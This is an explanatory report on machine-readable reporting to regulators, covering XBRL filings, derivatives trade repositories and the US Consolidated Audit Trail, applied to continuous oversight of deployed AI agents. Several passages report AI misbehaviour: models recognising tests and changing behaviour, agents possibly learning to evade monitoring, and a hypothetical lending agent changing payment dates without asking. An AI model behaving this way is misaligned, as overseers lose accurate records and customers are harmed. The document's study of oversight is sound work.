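# Machine-readable reporting to regulators and automated oversight of deployed AI agents

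## What continuous supervision by data would involve

Supervisory reporting is the regular or triggered delivery of data from a regulated firm to its regulator. Banks report their capital, power stations report their smokestack emissions, and drug makers report the side effects that patients and doctors notice. Much of this data is machine-readable, meaning that software can check and analyse it without a person retyping or interpreting it. Regulators of AI agents have far less information. They rely on documents that firms prepare before a product goes on sale, occasional examinations, and letters about incidents. Could a regulator instead follow deployed agents through a continuous flow of records?

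An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses that agents do this with only limited or intermittent human oversight. Continuous supervision could draw on telemetry, the records that a running system automatically makes of what it does, which agents can already produce.

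Regulators also have software to collect and analyse data about the firms they oversee, known as suptech, short for supervisory technology. Singapore's financial regulator coined the word in 2017, according to *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025). By 2024, 171 financial authorities in 107 countries reported live suptech tools, up from 54 agencies two years earlier. But only a few have reported that the tools are integral to how they supervise.

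### Six links in a chain

A record becomes useful only after six steps. An instrument or program captures an event. The firm describes the event in a vocabulary that other firms and the regulator share. The regulator receives the record, or at least gains access to it. Someone validates the record by checking that it is complete and plausible. Someone analyses it alongside other records. Finally, a person with the authority to do so acts on the result.

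A hypothetical lender lets an agent rearrange customers' repayment dates. One weekend, after a software update, the agent starts bringing payments forward without asking, and 400 people go overdrawn. If the lender logs the agent's chat messages but not its calls to the payment system, it has no record of the changes to report. If it logs the calls but files them under "account maintenance" while its competitors use "schedule change", a regulator searching for schedule changes will miss them. If the lender reports quarterly, the records could arrive eleven weeks after the damage. If a third of the rows lack a customer number and no check rejects them, nobody can match the changes to the overdrafts. Even if the data is clean, the pattern goes unnoticed when no analyst compares it with complaints. And if an analyst does spot the pattern, the warning may go to a colleague who cannot order a halt.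 Any one of these failures could leave the 400 customers no better off, even if the other five links worked.

The vocabulary link is harder than it looks. *From data reporting to data-sharing* (Crisanto, Kienecker and colleagues, 2020) covers ten financial authorities and traces how a bank turns its own data into a filing. The bank gathers data from its operations, maps it to the items the report needs, transforms those items according to the authority's instructions, and transmits the result. Banks define their internal data differently and the transformation takes expert judgement, so two banks can treat the same data differently. Austria's central bank replaced purely verbal instructions with rules in a kind of simplified program code, including one that computes whether a loan is 90 days past due. A regulator of agents would need something similar for much less settled concepts, such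 as what counts as one action, or whether a human who clicks "allow" forty times in an hour has approved each step. Firms' numbers will not be comparable until they answer such questions the same way.

Failures at the far end of the chain get less attention, perhaps because they happen inside the regulator. For *High expectation but low integration?*, Chiu and Prenio (2026) surveyed 43 financial authorities between February and April 2026. Eight had fully connected their systems for collecting data, assessing risk, monitoring compliance and managing supervisors' work. Fifteen had connected some of these systems, and twenty had connected none. All 43 belong to an informal network on supervisory technology, so other regulators may well be further behind. Where systems are separate, findings about the same risk can be stored in different places, and an important exchange with a firm may exist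 only in one supervisor's email. About two thirds of the authorities without integrated systems consider their separate tools good enough. Separate tools may be enough for a small authority with few firms to watch, but they are less likely to be enough for one that receives agent telemetry.

### Push, pull and query in place

Data can reach a regulator in three ways. Most reporting uses a push arrangement, in which the firm prepares the file and sends it.

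Under a pull arrangement, the regulator extracts the data itself. Among the ten authorities that Crisanto and colleagues studied, only the National Bank of Rwanda had such a system in operation. It collects data on individual customers and financial instruments from more than 600 institutions, including banks, insurers, pension funds and telecoms operators, some of it monthly and some daily. Each institution runs scripts that copy its operational data into a dedicated database, separate from its core banking systems, and the central bank draws from that database over an encrypted connection. As a useful side effect, institutions had to clean up their customer data. The firm no longer controls when data is delivered, but it still controls data capture because its own scripts fill the database.

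With query in place, the data stays where it is, and the regulator sends a question and receives only the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this method to study the safety of medicines through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health care organisations. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each organisation converts its billing and health records into a common format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. It then runs the analysis program itself and returns de-identified results to a central operations centre. Validation also happens partly on site, where a quality program checks for missing values and tables, then for contradictions between tables. Staff at the centre compare each new load of data with the previous one. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people are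 now adding new data, and that more than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to "FDA regulatory actions or discussion".

Querying data in place is useful for overseeing agents because the log of an agent that handles someone's email contains that person's email. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists user privacy and commercial secrecy among the main obstacles to government monitoring of AI in use, and querying in place eases both. However, the regulator can ask only what the common format allows for, which is a real limitation because the technology keeps failing in new ways.

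### How often the data arrives

When data is reported is a separate choice from whether firms send it or the regulator pulls it. Rwanda, for example, pulls some data monthly and some daily. Periodic reporting happens on fixed dates, whether or not anything went wrong. This makes firms easy to compare, but the data goes stale. Small US banks, for example, gave their regulator only aggregate figures once a quarter, which Crisanto and colleagues note can leave gaps in a crisis such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

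Event-triggered reporting starts when a specified event occurs, such as a serious incident. It can be fast, but somebody at the firm has to notice the event and decide that it meets the definition. If no reports arrive, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm is safe or is failing to notice incidents.

In continuous reporting, the regulator receives records as the system produces them or after a short, fixed delay, so a gap in the records is itself a warning. The records include uneventful runs, so the regulator can tell whether ten harmful runs occurred in a thousand or in ten million. Those two cases call for different responses, and the regulator could not tell them apart from incident letters alone. The volume of records is too large to handle without software that does most of the reading.

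The European Union's AI Act leans towards slower reporting. Stein and colleagues note that it requires providers to track some measures after release and to document serious incidents. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act relies largely on reporting before a system reaches the market, and that providers can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments through periodic reports. Such information may be accurate when filed but miss what agents do later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue for ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice, and add that better-drafted rules will not achieve it without staff and technical infrastructure.

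### Why agents make the question pressing

The most obvious reason to supervise agents through data is the volume of their activity. A company running 50 agents can generate more than 10,000 interactions between them every hour, according to *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026). A person who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review one hour of activity. The EU's AI Office, which shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 (Gardhouse and colleagues), many of whom do other work.

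OpenAI already uses an automated system to review the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, sort it by category and severity, and alert staff, IT Brief UK reported. Over five months the system covered tens of millions of runs, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Near-continuous review is therefore feasible at scale, at least inside one company that owns both the agents and the logs. It does not replace regulatory supervision, because the company that built the agents also set up the system that reviews them.

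Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use, because an agent that does well in one setting may do badly in another. In one small example, Anthropic had its Claude model run an office shop from a vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but results in Anthropic's own offices got much better after the company improved the models and the oversight tools. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when the same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

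There are more general reasons to expect this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, and that controlled tests cannot cover the variety of real use. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found the same in February 2026 and added that such models can change their behaviour in response. For those models, a clean test result is weak evidence of behaviour in deployment, which makes records from actual use more valuable.

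Monitoring has its own version of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls monitoring by the firm, or even directly by the regulator, the obvious solution, but warns that training that rewards an agent for reaching its goal may also teach it to evade monitoring. With a smokestack, only the owner might try to do that. It is probably sensible to prefer records that the agent cannot write or edit, which in the lending example means using the payment system's own log rather than the agent's account of what it did.

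### What practitioners say they can monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fullest list of the difficulties, by Rao and colleagues, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the invented lender.

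| Category | What it measures | A question about the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it change dates only when customers ask? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | How often do calls to the payment system fail? |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of what people receive | Do customers understand what they agreed to? |
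| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Can someone talk it into cancelling a debt? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does it give the notice that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Are more households falling behind across all lenders? |

A financial regulator would care most about the last two rows, and both are hard to fill. Compliance was one of the categories that drew the fewest remarks and excerpts, and most of the difficulties people raised there concerned what to monitor. No single lender can answer the question about households, however good its telemetry, because the answer requires records from all lenders in the same vocabulary.

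NIST AI 800-4 collects expert opinion and does not measure whether any kind of monitoring works. Its participants were mostly concerned with organisations monitoring their own systems rather than reporting to an authority, but the gaps they named correspond closely to the links in the chain. They described a lack of standards for methods and tools, difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, and poor arrangements for sharing incidents. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. How often to monitor is also listed as an open question.

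### What to ask of any reporting regime

Little is settled for AI, so the better evidence comes from industries that have run such chains for years. Four questions help identify what matters in each.

The regulated firm usually controls the sensor, even where the regulator pulls the data. With AI, control may also be spread across several firms, or rest with nobody a regulator can easily reach. Stein and colleagues point out that the developer of a model, the company that hosts it and the company that builds an application on it each hold different information, and that people can run openly available models on their own hardware.

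A format check can confirm that a field contains a number, but only someone with independent access to the underlying events can verify that the number is true.

The effect of reporting depends on what the regulator does with the data. Reports that nobody reads may still deter some violations, but firms learn fairly quickly which reports draw a response.

The hardest question to answer is whether conduct changed. It is also the easiest to replace with a count, such as filings received or studies completed. Sentinel's 120-odd studies show that the FDA uses the system, but not how many patients avoided harm. Some fields have stronger evidence. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

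## Bank and company filings in XBRL

In 2005 US bank regulators began collecting banks' quarterly accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that attaches a defined tag to every figure so that software can identify it. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, adopted XBRL for company accounts. Bank filings became much cleaner within a quarter, but company filings are still hard to compare. Since the technology was the same, the difference comes mostly from how the regulators used it.

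### How XBRL describes a number

In XBRL, a tagged number is a fact. It has a concept (what the number measures), an entity (whose number it is), a period, a unit and a value. An invented bank might file these three facts:

| Concept | Entity | Period | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Harbor Bank | 30 September 2025 | US dollars | 500 million |
| Liabilities | Harbor Bank | 30 September 2025 | US dollars | 460 million |
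| Equity | Harbor Bank | 30 September 2025 | US dollars | 45 million |

The concepts come from a taxonomy, a published dictionary that defines each one and records how it relates to the others. For example, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and a validation rule expresses this as a formula. Software adds 460 million and 45 million, gets 505 million, and flags the 5 million difference from the reported assets.

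The check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. Suppose Harbor's equity is 40 million but someone typed 45 million. Correcting the typo makes the sheet balance, but so does raising assets to 505 million, which is false. Some errors also pass the check. If the bank enters all three correct figures a thousand times too large, 500 billion still equals 460 billion plus 40 billion. To catch that error, the software has to compare the figures with something outside the balance sheet, such as the previous quarter's filing.

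Other rules check whether a value makes sense for its concept, for example by looking for negative numbers where only zero or a positive number is possible. XBRL US, an association that promotes the format, publishes rules of this kind for company filings. One flags an income tax expense reported without the matching tax rate. Its error message gives the concept, value, period and unit so the preparer can find the fact.

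### The bank Call Report

Every insured commercial bank in the US files a quarterly Call Report containing its balance sheet, income statement and supporting schedules. Regulators use it to judge the bank's financial health. About 8,200 banks were filing in 2005. Electronic filing had been compulsory since 1998, but the data still contained errors. Martin Henning, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told Bank Systems & Technology that the agency accepted whatever banks sent. Its analysts then spent two to three weeks checking figures and contacting banks by phone, email or fax.

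The new system, the Central Data Repository, began receiving reports on 1 October 2005, the day after the third quarter ended. The three agencies that share the Call Report had first merged their separate lists of checks, according to Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006). They published the checks and the form's definitions as an XBRL taxonomy, and the companies that sell reporting software to banks built the checks into their products. If a report failed tests such as the balance sheet equation, the software would not send it, according to American Banker's *FDIC Says XBRL-Only Format Is Good Fit for Call Reports*. A bank could still report an unusual figure, such as assets that had doubled in a year because of an acquisition, if it attached an explanation. Bankers saw little change on their screens, but software firms had to rewrite their systems.

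The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the agencies' joint council, published before-and-after figures in *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006). Henning gave *American Banker* another comparison.

| Measure | Old process | New process | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings clean on arrival | 66% | 95% | FFIEC |
| Filings whose arithmetic added up | 70% | 100% | FFIEC |
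| Filings clean four weeks after quarter-end | 60% | 90% | American Banker |
| Banks per analyst | 450–500 | 550–600 | FFIEC |
| Days after quarter-end until analysts finished | 48 | 41 | FFIEC |

These figures make the new system look slightly better than it was. The 100% was guaranteed, because the software would not send a report that did not add up. The rise from 66% to 95% comes partly from a change of definition. Under the old system, banks could not attach explanations, so a correct but surprising figure counted against them. Henning's comparison is fairer, because in both quarters a report counted as clean only once someone had explained its anomalies. It still shows problem filings falling from 3,300 to 820.

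The filing-quality figures cover only the new system's first quarter, and all of them come from the agencies that ran the project. The FFIEC paper also lists a contact at Unisys, the contractor that built the repository. The improvement is still easy to believe, because a bank that cannot file until its sums are right will correct them.

The effect of this on supervision is much less clear. The Federal Enterprise Architecture Program Management Office's *Transforming Data Collection with Enterprise Architecture* puts the annual saving in FDIC staff costs at more than $500,000. It also credits the system with alerting supervisors to banks' problems sooner, but lists this as a hard-to-measure result and gives no count of troubled banks caught earlier. Reporting was also still far from continuous. Banks filed quarterly, and most had 30 days after the quarter ended to do so, so a loan that went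 bad on 1 July might not show up until the end of October.

### Company filings and their errors

The SEC phased in its XBRL mandate over three years, starting with companies that had more than $5 billion of publicly held shares and reaching the smallest in 2011. The tags went into an exhibit separate from the official filing, which remained a human-readable document. Some companies finished that document first, then copied its numbers into the exhibit and tagged them there, so the exhibit could contain errors that the document did not.

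*Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data*, by the law firm Davies, lists mistakes that SEC staff repeatedly found: positive numbers entered as negative, billions in place of millions, untagged figures and missing calculations. Sign errors are easy to make because most XBRL concepts take a positive value, however the number appears on the page. For example, an accountant might print a cost of 40 in brackets to show that it is a deduction, and the person tagging it might enter −40. Software that subtracts the cost from revenue of 100 would then compute 100 − (−40) and report a profit of 140 instead of 60.

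In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read. The largest companies had to switch in 2019 and the smallest by 2021. There was little evidence at the time that this would reduce errors. For the SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018), staff checked 25 early Inline filings and each company's previous filing for wrong negative values, and found one, in an Inline filing. The sample was small, and most of the early volunteers already used software that produced the document and its tags together. The better argument for Inline XBRL is that it removes the separate tagged copy of a company's accounts, which could differ from the readable one.

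### Custom tags

The most persistent problem is unnecessary custom tags, which arithmetic checks cannot detect. A company may create its own tag when the taxonomy has none that fits, but using a different label is not a good enough reason. In the SEC's example, a company that calls its gross profit "gross margin" should use the standard tag because the two terms mean the same thing. If it creates its own tag instead, its filing still adds up, but an analyst who searches for gross profit across companies will miss the figure. Similarly, a regulator would miss the hypothetical lender's schedule changes if they were reported under "account maintenance".

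The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) covers filings from 2009 to October 2013 but excludes industries, such as insurance, that always need many custom tags. Among companies where more than half the line-item tags were custom, 96% were smaller filers. The SEC had expected the reverse, since small companies should have simpler accounts. When staff looked at individual tags, they found that larger companies' custom tags were generally appropriate, but smaller companies often created a custom tag when a standard one was available.

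Filing software and services may partly explain the high rates. The staff found that 64% of the small companies with high rates used the same few outside providers. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside those providers' overall market share, because a provider with many small clients would appear often anyway.

A company could hide bad news by giving a figure a custom tag that keeps it out of comparisons. The closest evidence on whether companies do this comes from *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025), a study of US companies' annual reports. It found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that heavy users were more likely to receive SEC comment letters. After that scrutiny, companies used a smaller share of custom tags. This looks more like poor bookkeeping than concealment, although an association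 cannot establish motive and both could produce identical tags. The decline also suggests that companies improve their tagging when someone at the regulator reads it.

Companies overall have been slow to reduce their use of custom tags, which they create themselves. Custom tags averaged 20% of line items in 2014 and 19% in 2016, Compliance Week reported. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) shows 17% for 2019 and 19% to 21% for 2020, depending on company size. XBRL US (2025) gives 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. SEC staff slightly changed which tags they counted over this period, so the small movements mean little.

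### What tagging cost and what it achieved

The main surveys of XBRL tagging costs, summarized in the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), produced very different estimates. In 2018 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants surveyed 1,032 smaller companies and found a median of $2,500 a year for fully outsourced tagging. A survey of 139 companies, submitted by the Nasdaq stock exchange, found a median of $7,500 per quarterly report, or $22,500 a year excluding the annual report. SEC staff think the gap may arise because Nasdaq's sample included larger companies with longer accounts.

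Estimates of staff time differ too. XBRL US surveyed 26 companies in 2025 and estimated about 22 hours per filing, but the SEC kept its own estimate of 53 hours, partly because such a small sample may not be representative. XBRL US promotes the format, and Nasdaq's customers include the companies that pay for tagging, so neither outside group is neutral.

The research on the benefits of tagging is mostly favourable. SEC staff cite studies that found more informative share prices and, in some cases, lower audit fees. They also cite Elizabeth Blankespoor's *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2019) to support the view that closer outside monitoring led companies to publish more numbers rather than hide information.

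The same report lists contrary work, including a 2015 paper by Sandip Dhole and colleagues on whether the mandate made accounts more comparable. Hui Du and Kean Wu (2018) found that tagged reports came out faster at larger companies but not at the smallest. The SEC report gives the direction of these findings but few effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much tagging mattered. The phased start let researchers compare companies that had begun tagging with those that had not, but the largest companies began first, which makes it harder to separate the effects of tagging and size.

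Congress requires the SEC to summarise enforcement actions that resulted from tagged data, and the June 2026 report describes only two investigations. One led to a 2023 settlement with the Colombian financial group Grupo Aval and a related company. The other led to charges in October 2024 against four companies, including Unisys, over their cybersecurity disclosures. SEC staff write that such violations would have been much harder to detect and pursue without the data, but they do not say that tags supplied the first clue in either case. Staff also use the data for routine work. One internal program highlights potentially high-risk figures, which may prompt questions to companies without leading to enforcement actions.

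Language models could change the value of tagging, since they can read ordinary text. So far, tags seem to help them. The SEC report cites *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* (Farr and colleagues, 2025), which found that errors of scale almost disappeared when models received XBRL data. Newer models may need tags less, and a capable one could probably work out without tags that one company's "gross margin" is another's "gross profit".

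### Why the results differed

The Call Report is a closed form, so a bank fills in the boxes that regulators chose and cannot add its own. The bank's software ran the regulators' checks, so the bank never submitted a report with bad arithmetic. Agency analysts also had to work through the reports every quarter, so errors took up agency time immediately and the agencies had a strong reason to prevent them.

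The SEC had good reason to let companies add their own tags, because an airline and a drug maker do not have the same accounts. But it left the choice of tags to companies and their filing agents. Its filing system checked the exhibits for technical faults, not for whether a custom tag was necessary. The SEC was also slow to correct poor choices. Before it issued guidance on custom tags in July 2014, it had said almost nothing about XBRL for nearly three years, and *XBRL* (2014), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, describes earlier doubts about whether the agency had given up.

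With a closed form, as with querying data in place, the regulator learns only about what it thought to ask. A shared vocabulary for AI agents' records would therefore probably have to allow additions. Judging by the SEC's experience, someone should review those additions from the start, and the regulator should add the common ones to the standard list before firms settle on different names for the same thing.

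The SEC has moved a little closer to the banks' approach. It announced that from 16 March 2026 it would suspend some filings for XBRL errors that had previously only triggered warnings, according to Cooley's *SEC to Start Suspending Filings with XBRL Errors in Filing Fee Exhibits*. The stricter check applies to the exhibit that calculates the company's filing fee, not to its financial statements. In June, XBRL US (2026) reported that the SEC's inspector general was evaluating whether the office that runs the filing system does enough to promote reliable submissions.

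Other changes could reduce XBRL reporting. In May 2026 the SEC asked whether companies with total assets of $35 million or less should be exempt from XBRL in some or all of their regular reports (XBRL US, 2026). An exemption would save those companies money but leave investors without comparable data on them. The agency was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda in mid-October, according to *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026).

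Nine federal agencies, including the SEC and the bank regulators, have agreed on joint data standards under a 2022 law. The standards identify every firm by one international code, the Legal Entity Identifier, which should make it easier to match records across agencies. XBRL US (2026) reported that the standards set out general principles for file formats, such as making data fully searchable and clearly defining its meaning. The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but Orrick's *Agencies finalize joint data standards under Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026) explains that no firm has to report differently until its own agency adopts the standards.

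## Transaction records and direct data access in financial supervision

A balance sheet contains only totals, even if it is perfectly tagged. Suppose three banks each report €10 billion of insurance against their borrowers' defaults. Each bank looks safe, but all three bought the insurance from the same insurer, which has only €12 billion to pay them. Regulators could discover this from a list of contracts naming both parties, but not from more frequent totals.

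By 2008, banks had bought much of their protection against default through credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller compensates it if a named borrower defaults. AIG, a large American insurer, had sold these swaps to many big banks, and the US government rescued it that year partly because its failure would have hurt so many of them at once. Firms mostly agreed these contracts privately, and regulators had no complete record of who owed what to whom. In September 2009 the G20 governments agreed on principles for reforming the market. O'Malia (2013), then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, said in a speech that many American swap rules go back to those principles. The new rules made firms report every privately agreed swap to a swap data repository, a database that supplies regulators with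 data.

### Swap reports that staff could not search

In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that a trader in its London office had built up. The position was so large that other traders called him the London Whale. Swap reporting was supposed to expose positions like this, but O'Malia (2013) said in a March speech, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, that CFTC staff "cannot find the London Whale" in the data.

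The CFTC had told firms what to report but not in what format, so more than 70 swap dealers sent data in their own internal formats. Dealers could use different names for the same contract, so a search for one name could miss contracts listed under another and make the exposure look smaller than it was. Each swap also had more than a thousand data fields, many of them empty. The agency was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load them without crashing. Bank regulators had avoided this with the Call Report by publishing definitions and checks before the first filing.

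O'Malia was arguing that the CFTC had rushed its rules, so he had a reason to emphasize the failures. Compulsory reporting also began only around the start of 2013, after JPMorgan took its loss, and he did not say whether JPMorgan's position should have been in the files. But the faults he described would also have hidden a new position like it. In a later speech on the CFTC's website, more than a year after reporting began, he said the agency "still cannot crunch the data" to measure risk in the market.

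### Two reports of every trade

In the European Union, both sides of a derivative contract report it, usually to a private database called a trade repository, by the end of the next working day. The repository rejects reports that break the format rules, then pairs each remaining report with the other side's and compares the two. Company accounts lack this comparison, which exposes errors that arithmetic checks miss, such as a bank entering every figure a thousand times too large.

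The check is weaker when a firm delegates its reporting, which the rules allow. If a small power company lets its bank report for both of them, the two reports come from one system and will match even when they are wrong.

At first, many reports had no matching report. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) called the matching rate unsatisfactory, six years after ESMA and national regulators began a joint plan to improve the data. For 2021, ESMA found about 5 million derivatives that lacked the required pair of reports. More than 20% lacked the legally required daily update of their value, which regulators need to see who is losing money on a contract.

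In 2024 the EU introduced a common template for all repositories and a global code for identifying products. Repositories rejected about 20% of reports at launch, but only 1% to 2.5% by February 2025, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on quality and use of data* (2025). ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows that faults in the accepted reports fell too. The percentages below are shares of the records that ESMA checked for each fault.

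| Fault | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A report has no partner | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two sides report different numbers of open positions | About 55% | 10–12% |
| The two sides report different numbers of new trades | About 50% | Under 20% |
| The valuation is out of date | 25% | Under 5% |
| The valuation is missing | Over 25% at its peak, in spring 2025 | About 10% |
| The maturity date is blank or implausible | About 11% | About 2% |

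These are large improvements, but the series starts just after the switch, when firms were still converting old records. About 36% of open derivatives needed upgrading at launch. Some of the fall therefore reflects recovery from the disruption, and the figures do not show how much better the new data are than the old.

Regulators also followed up with individual firms. Under the procedure in ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025), ESMA passes the details of any firm responsible for at least 1% of the incorrect reports in the EU to national regulators. In late 2024 it began a round in which 18 national regulators were to contact 86 firms about 228 faults. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved for 149 of those faults (65%). ESMA attributes the improvement largely to the follow-up. That is plausible, but data quality was rising almost everywhere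 that year, and the firms with the worst records had the most room to improve, so some would have improved without being contacted.

Fines probably contributed little to this. National regulators imposed two sanctions or similar measures for faulty derivatives reports in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000, down from seven measures and about €343,000 in fines in 2023.

Some apparent errors need human judgment. Between August and December 2020, ESMA sent national regulators 2,309 suspicious values in 25 batches, and the regulators responded to 13. Firms corrected several of the values, but others turned out to be real. A rule that automatically rejected every extreme figure would have discarded those accurate reports, which may be the ones a supervisor most needs to see.

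During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, some national regulators checked derivatives reports almost daily to judge market conditions. ESMA staff combined the reports with other records to estimate how much cash certain pension-linked funds would have to raise if interest rates jumped. That estimate required the terms of each swap, so they could not have made it from totals. But ESMA reports that the European Central Bank's financial stability staff still find that poor data quality limits what they can do.

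ESMA is looking for ways to cut duplicate reporting across its regimes. Firms would save money by reporting the same trade once instead of under several laws. But if the changes also let only one side of a trade report it, regulators would lose the comparison between the two sides' reports that produced the first three rows of the table.

### Every order in the US stock market

Swap reports describe deals that firms have made. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers US shares and stock options, also records orders, whether or not they lead to a trade. Before the CAT, regulators relied heavily on "blue sheets", questionnaires that they sent to brokers, at first on blue paper and later in electronic form. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that blue sheets cover completed trades but not orders, changes or cancellations.

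Records of cancelled orders help regulators detect spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to sell shares without intending to complete them. Other traders see the orders and the price dips. The trader then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders. A list of completed trades would include the purchase, which looks ordinary, but not the cancelled orders.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records every step in the handling of an order. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The first exchange fills its part. The investor lowers the price on the rest, then cancels it. Brokers and exchanges report the original order, both routings, the execution, the price change and the cancellation as separate events. Each event carries an identifier, which the CAT's processor uses to link the events in a "daisy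 chain" with a single number. Another code lets regulators follow the same customer across brokers. An AI agent's run is similar in that one instruction can lead to dozens of tool calls through several firms' systems.

The recorded order of events depends on the accuracy of firms' clocks. If a broker's clock runs fast, an exchange can appear to fill an order before the broker sent it. The SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to check them during the trading day, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

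Building the CAT took much longer than expected. The SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, to create it in 2012, approved their plan in 2016, and was told in July 2024 that it was complete. FINRA kept its older audit trail running until the CAT met set standards of accuracy and reliability, then retired the older system in September 2021. Regulators replacing one reporting system with another should likewise run both for a time, though firms pay for both during the overlap.

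The CAT plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, roughly 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' and FINRA's first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. That is about $3.80 per million records in the original plan and about $1.60 in practice, if 2025 volumes were similar to those of 2024. Each record therefore cost less than planned, but the total cost rose because the volume was more than ten times the forecast. Agent telemetry will probably be just as hard to budget for, because the number of records depends on how busy the agents are.

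The 2026 budget for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) is about $156 million. In March the SEC approved further savings by shortening how long the CAT keeps data and dropping some processing (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). The cuts also reduced functions that regulators rarely used, so some of the detail was evidently not worth what it cost.

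### Who can see it and who pays

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same database as their orders. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance of people not suspected of wrongdoing. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges and FINRA leave out social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth, and in January 2026 it removed the plan's requirement to collect customer information.

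Regulators can still track a customer's trades by code, but they must ask the broker who the customer is. This is a partial version of querying data in place, since the most sensitive field stays at the firm. It makes investigations slower, but a thief who broke into the database would find trading patterns without names. That tradeoff seems reasonable, because investigators need a name only after they have found something suspicious.

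The dispute over who should pay for the CAT has been harder to settle. The exchanges and brokers paid for it, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the cost. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group had brought the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Opponents challenged the funding again in March 2026, and a separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

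On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the CAT (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). According to Legis1, exchanges and brokers would still send substantially the same records, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses, and Congress would pay for the system. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SIFMA, the main brokers' association, had asked for this change in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, arguing that the existing arrangement led to insular decisions and large overruns. Public funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but it would expose the CAT to yearly budget politics.

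In April, before making the proposal and 14 years after ordering the CAT, the SEC asked for public comments on the whole system. The first topic on its list was the CAT's regulatory purpose.

### Rwanda's direct extraction

All these systems depend on firms sending files. The National Bank of Rwanda's pull system, described in the first section, is probably the closest thing in finance to continuous extraction by a regulator, but even its most frequent data are only daily. EU derivatives reports, which firms send, arrive about as fast.

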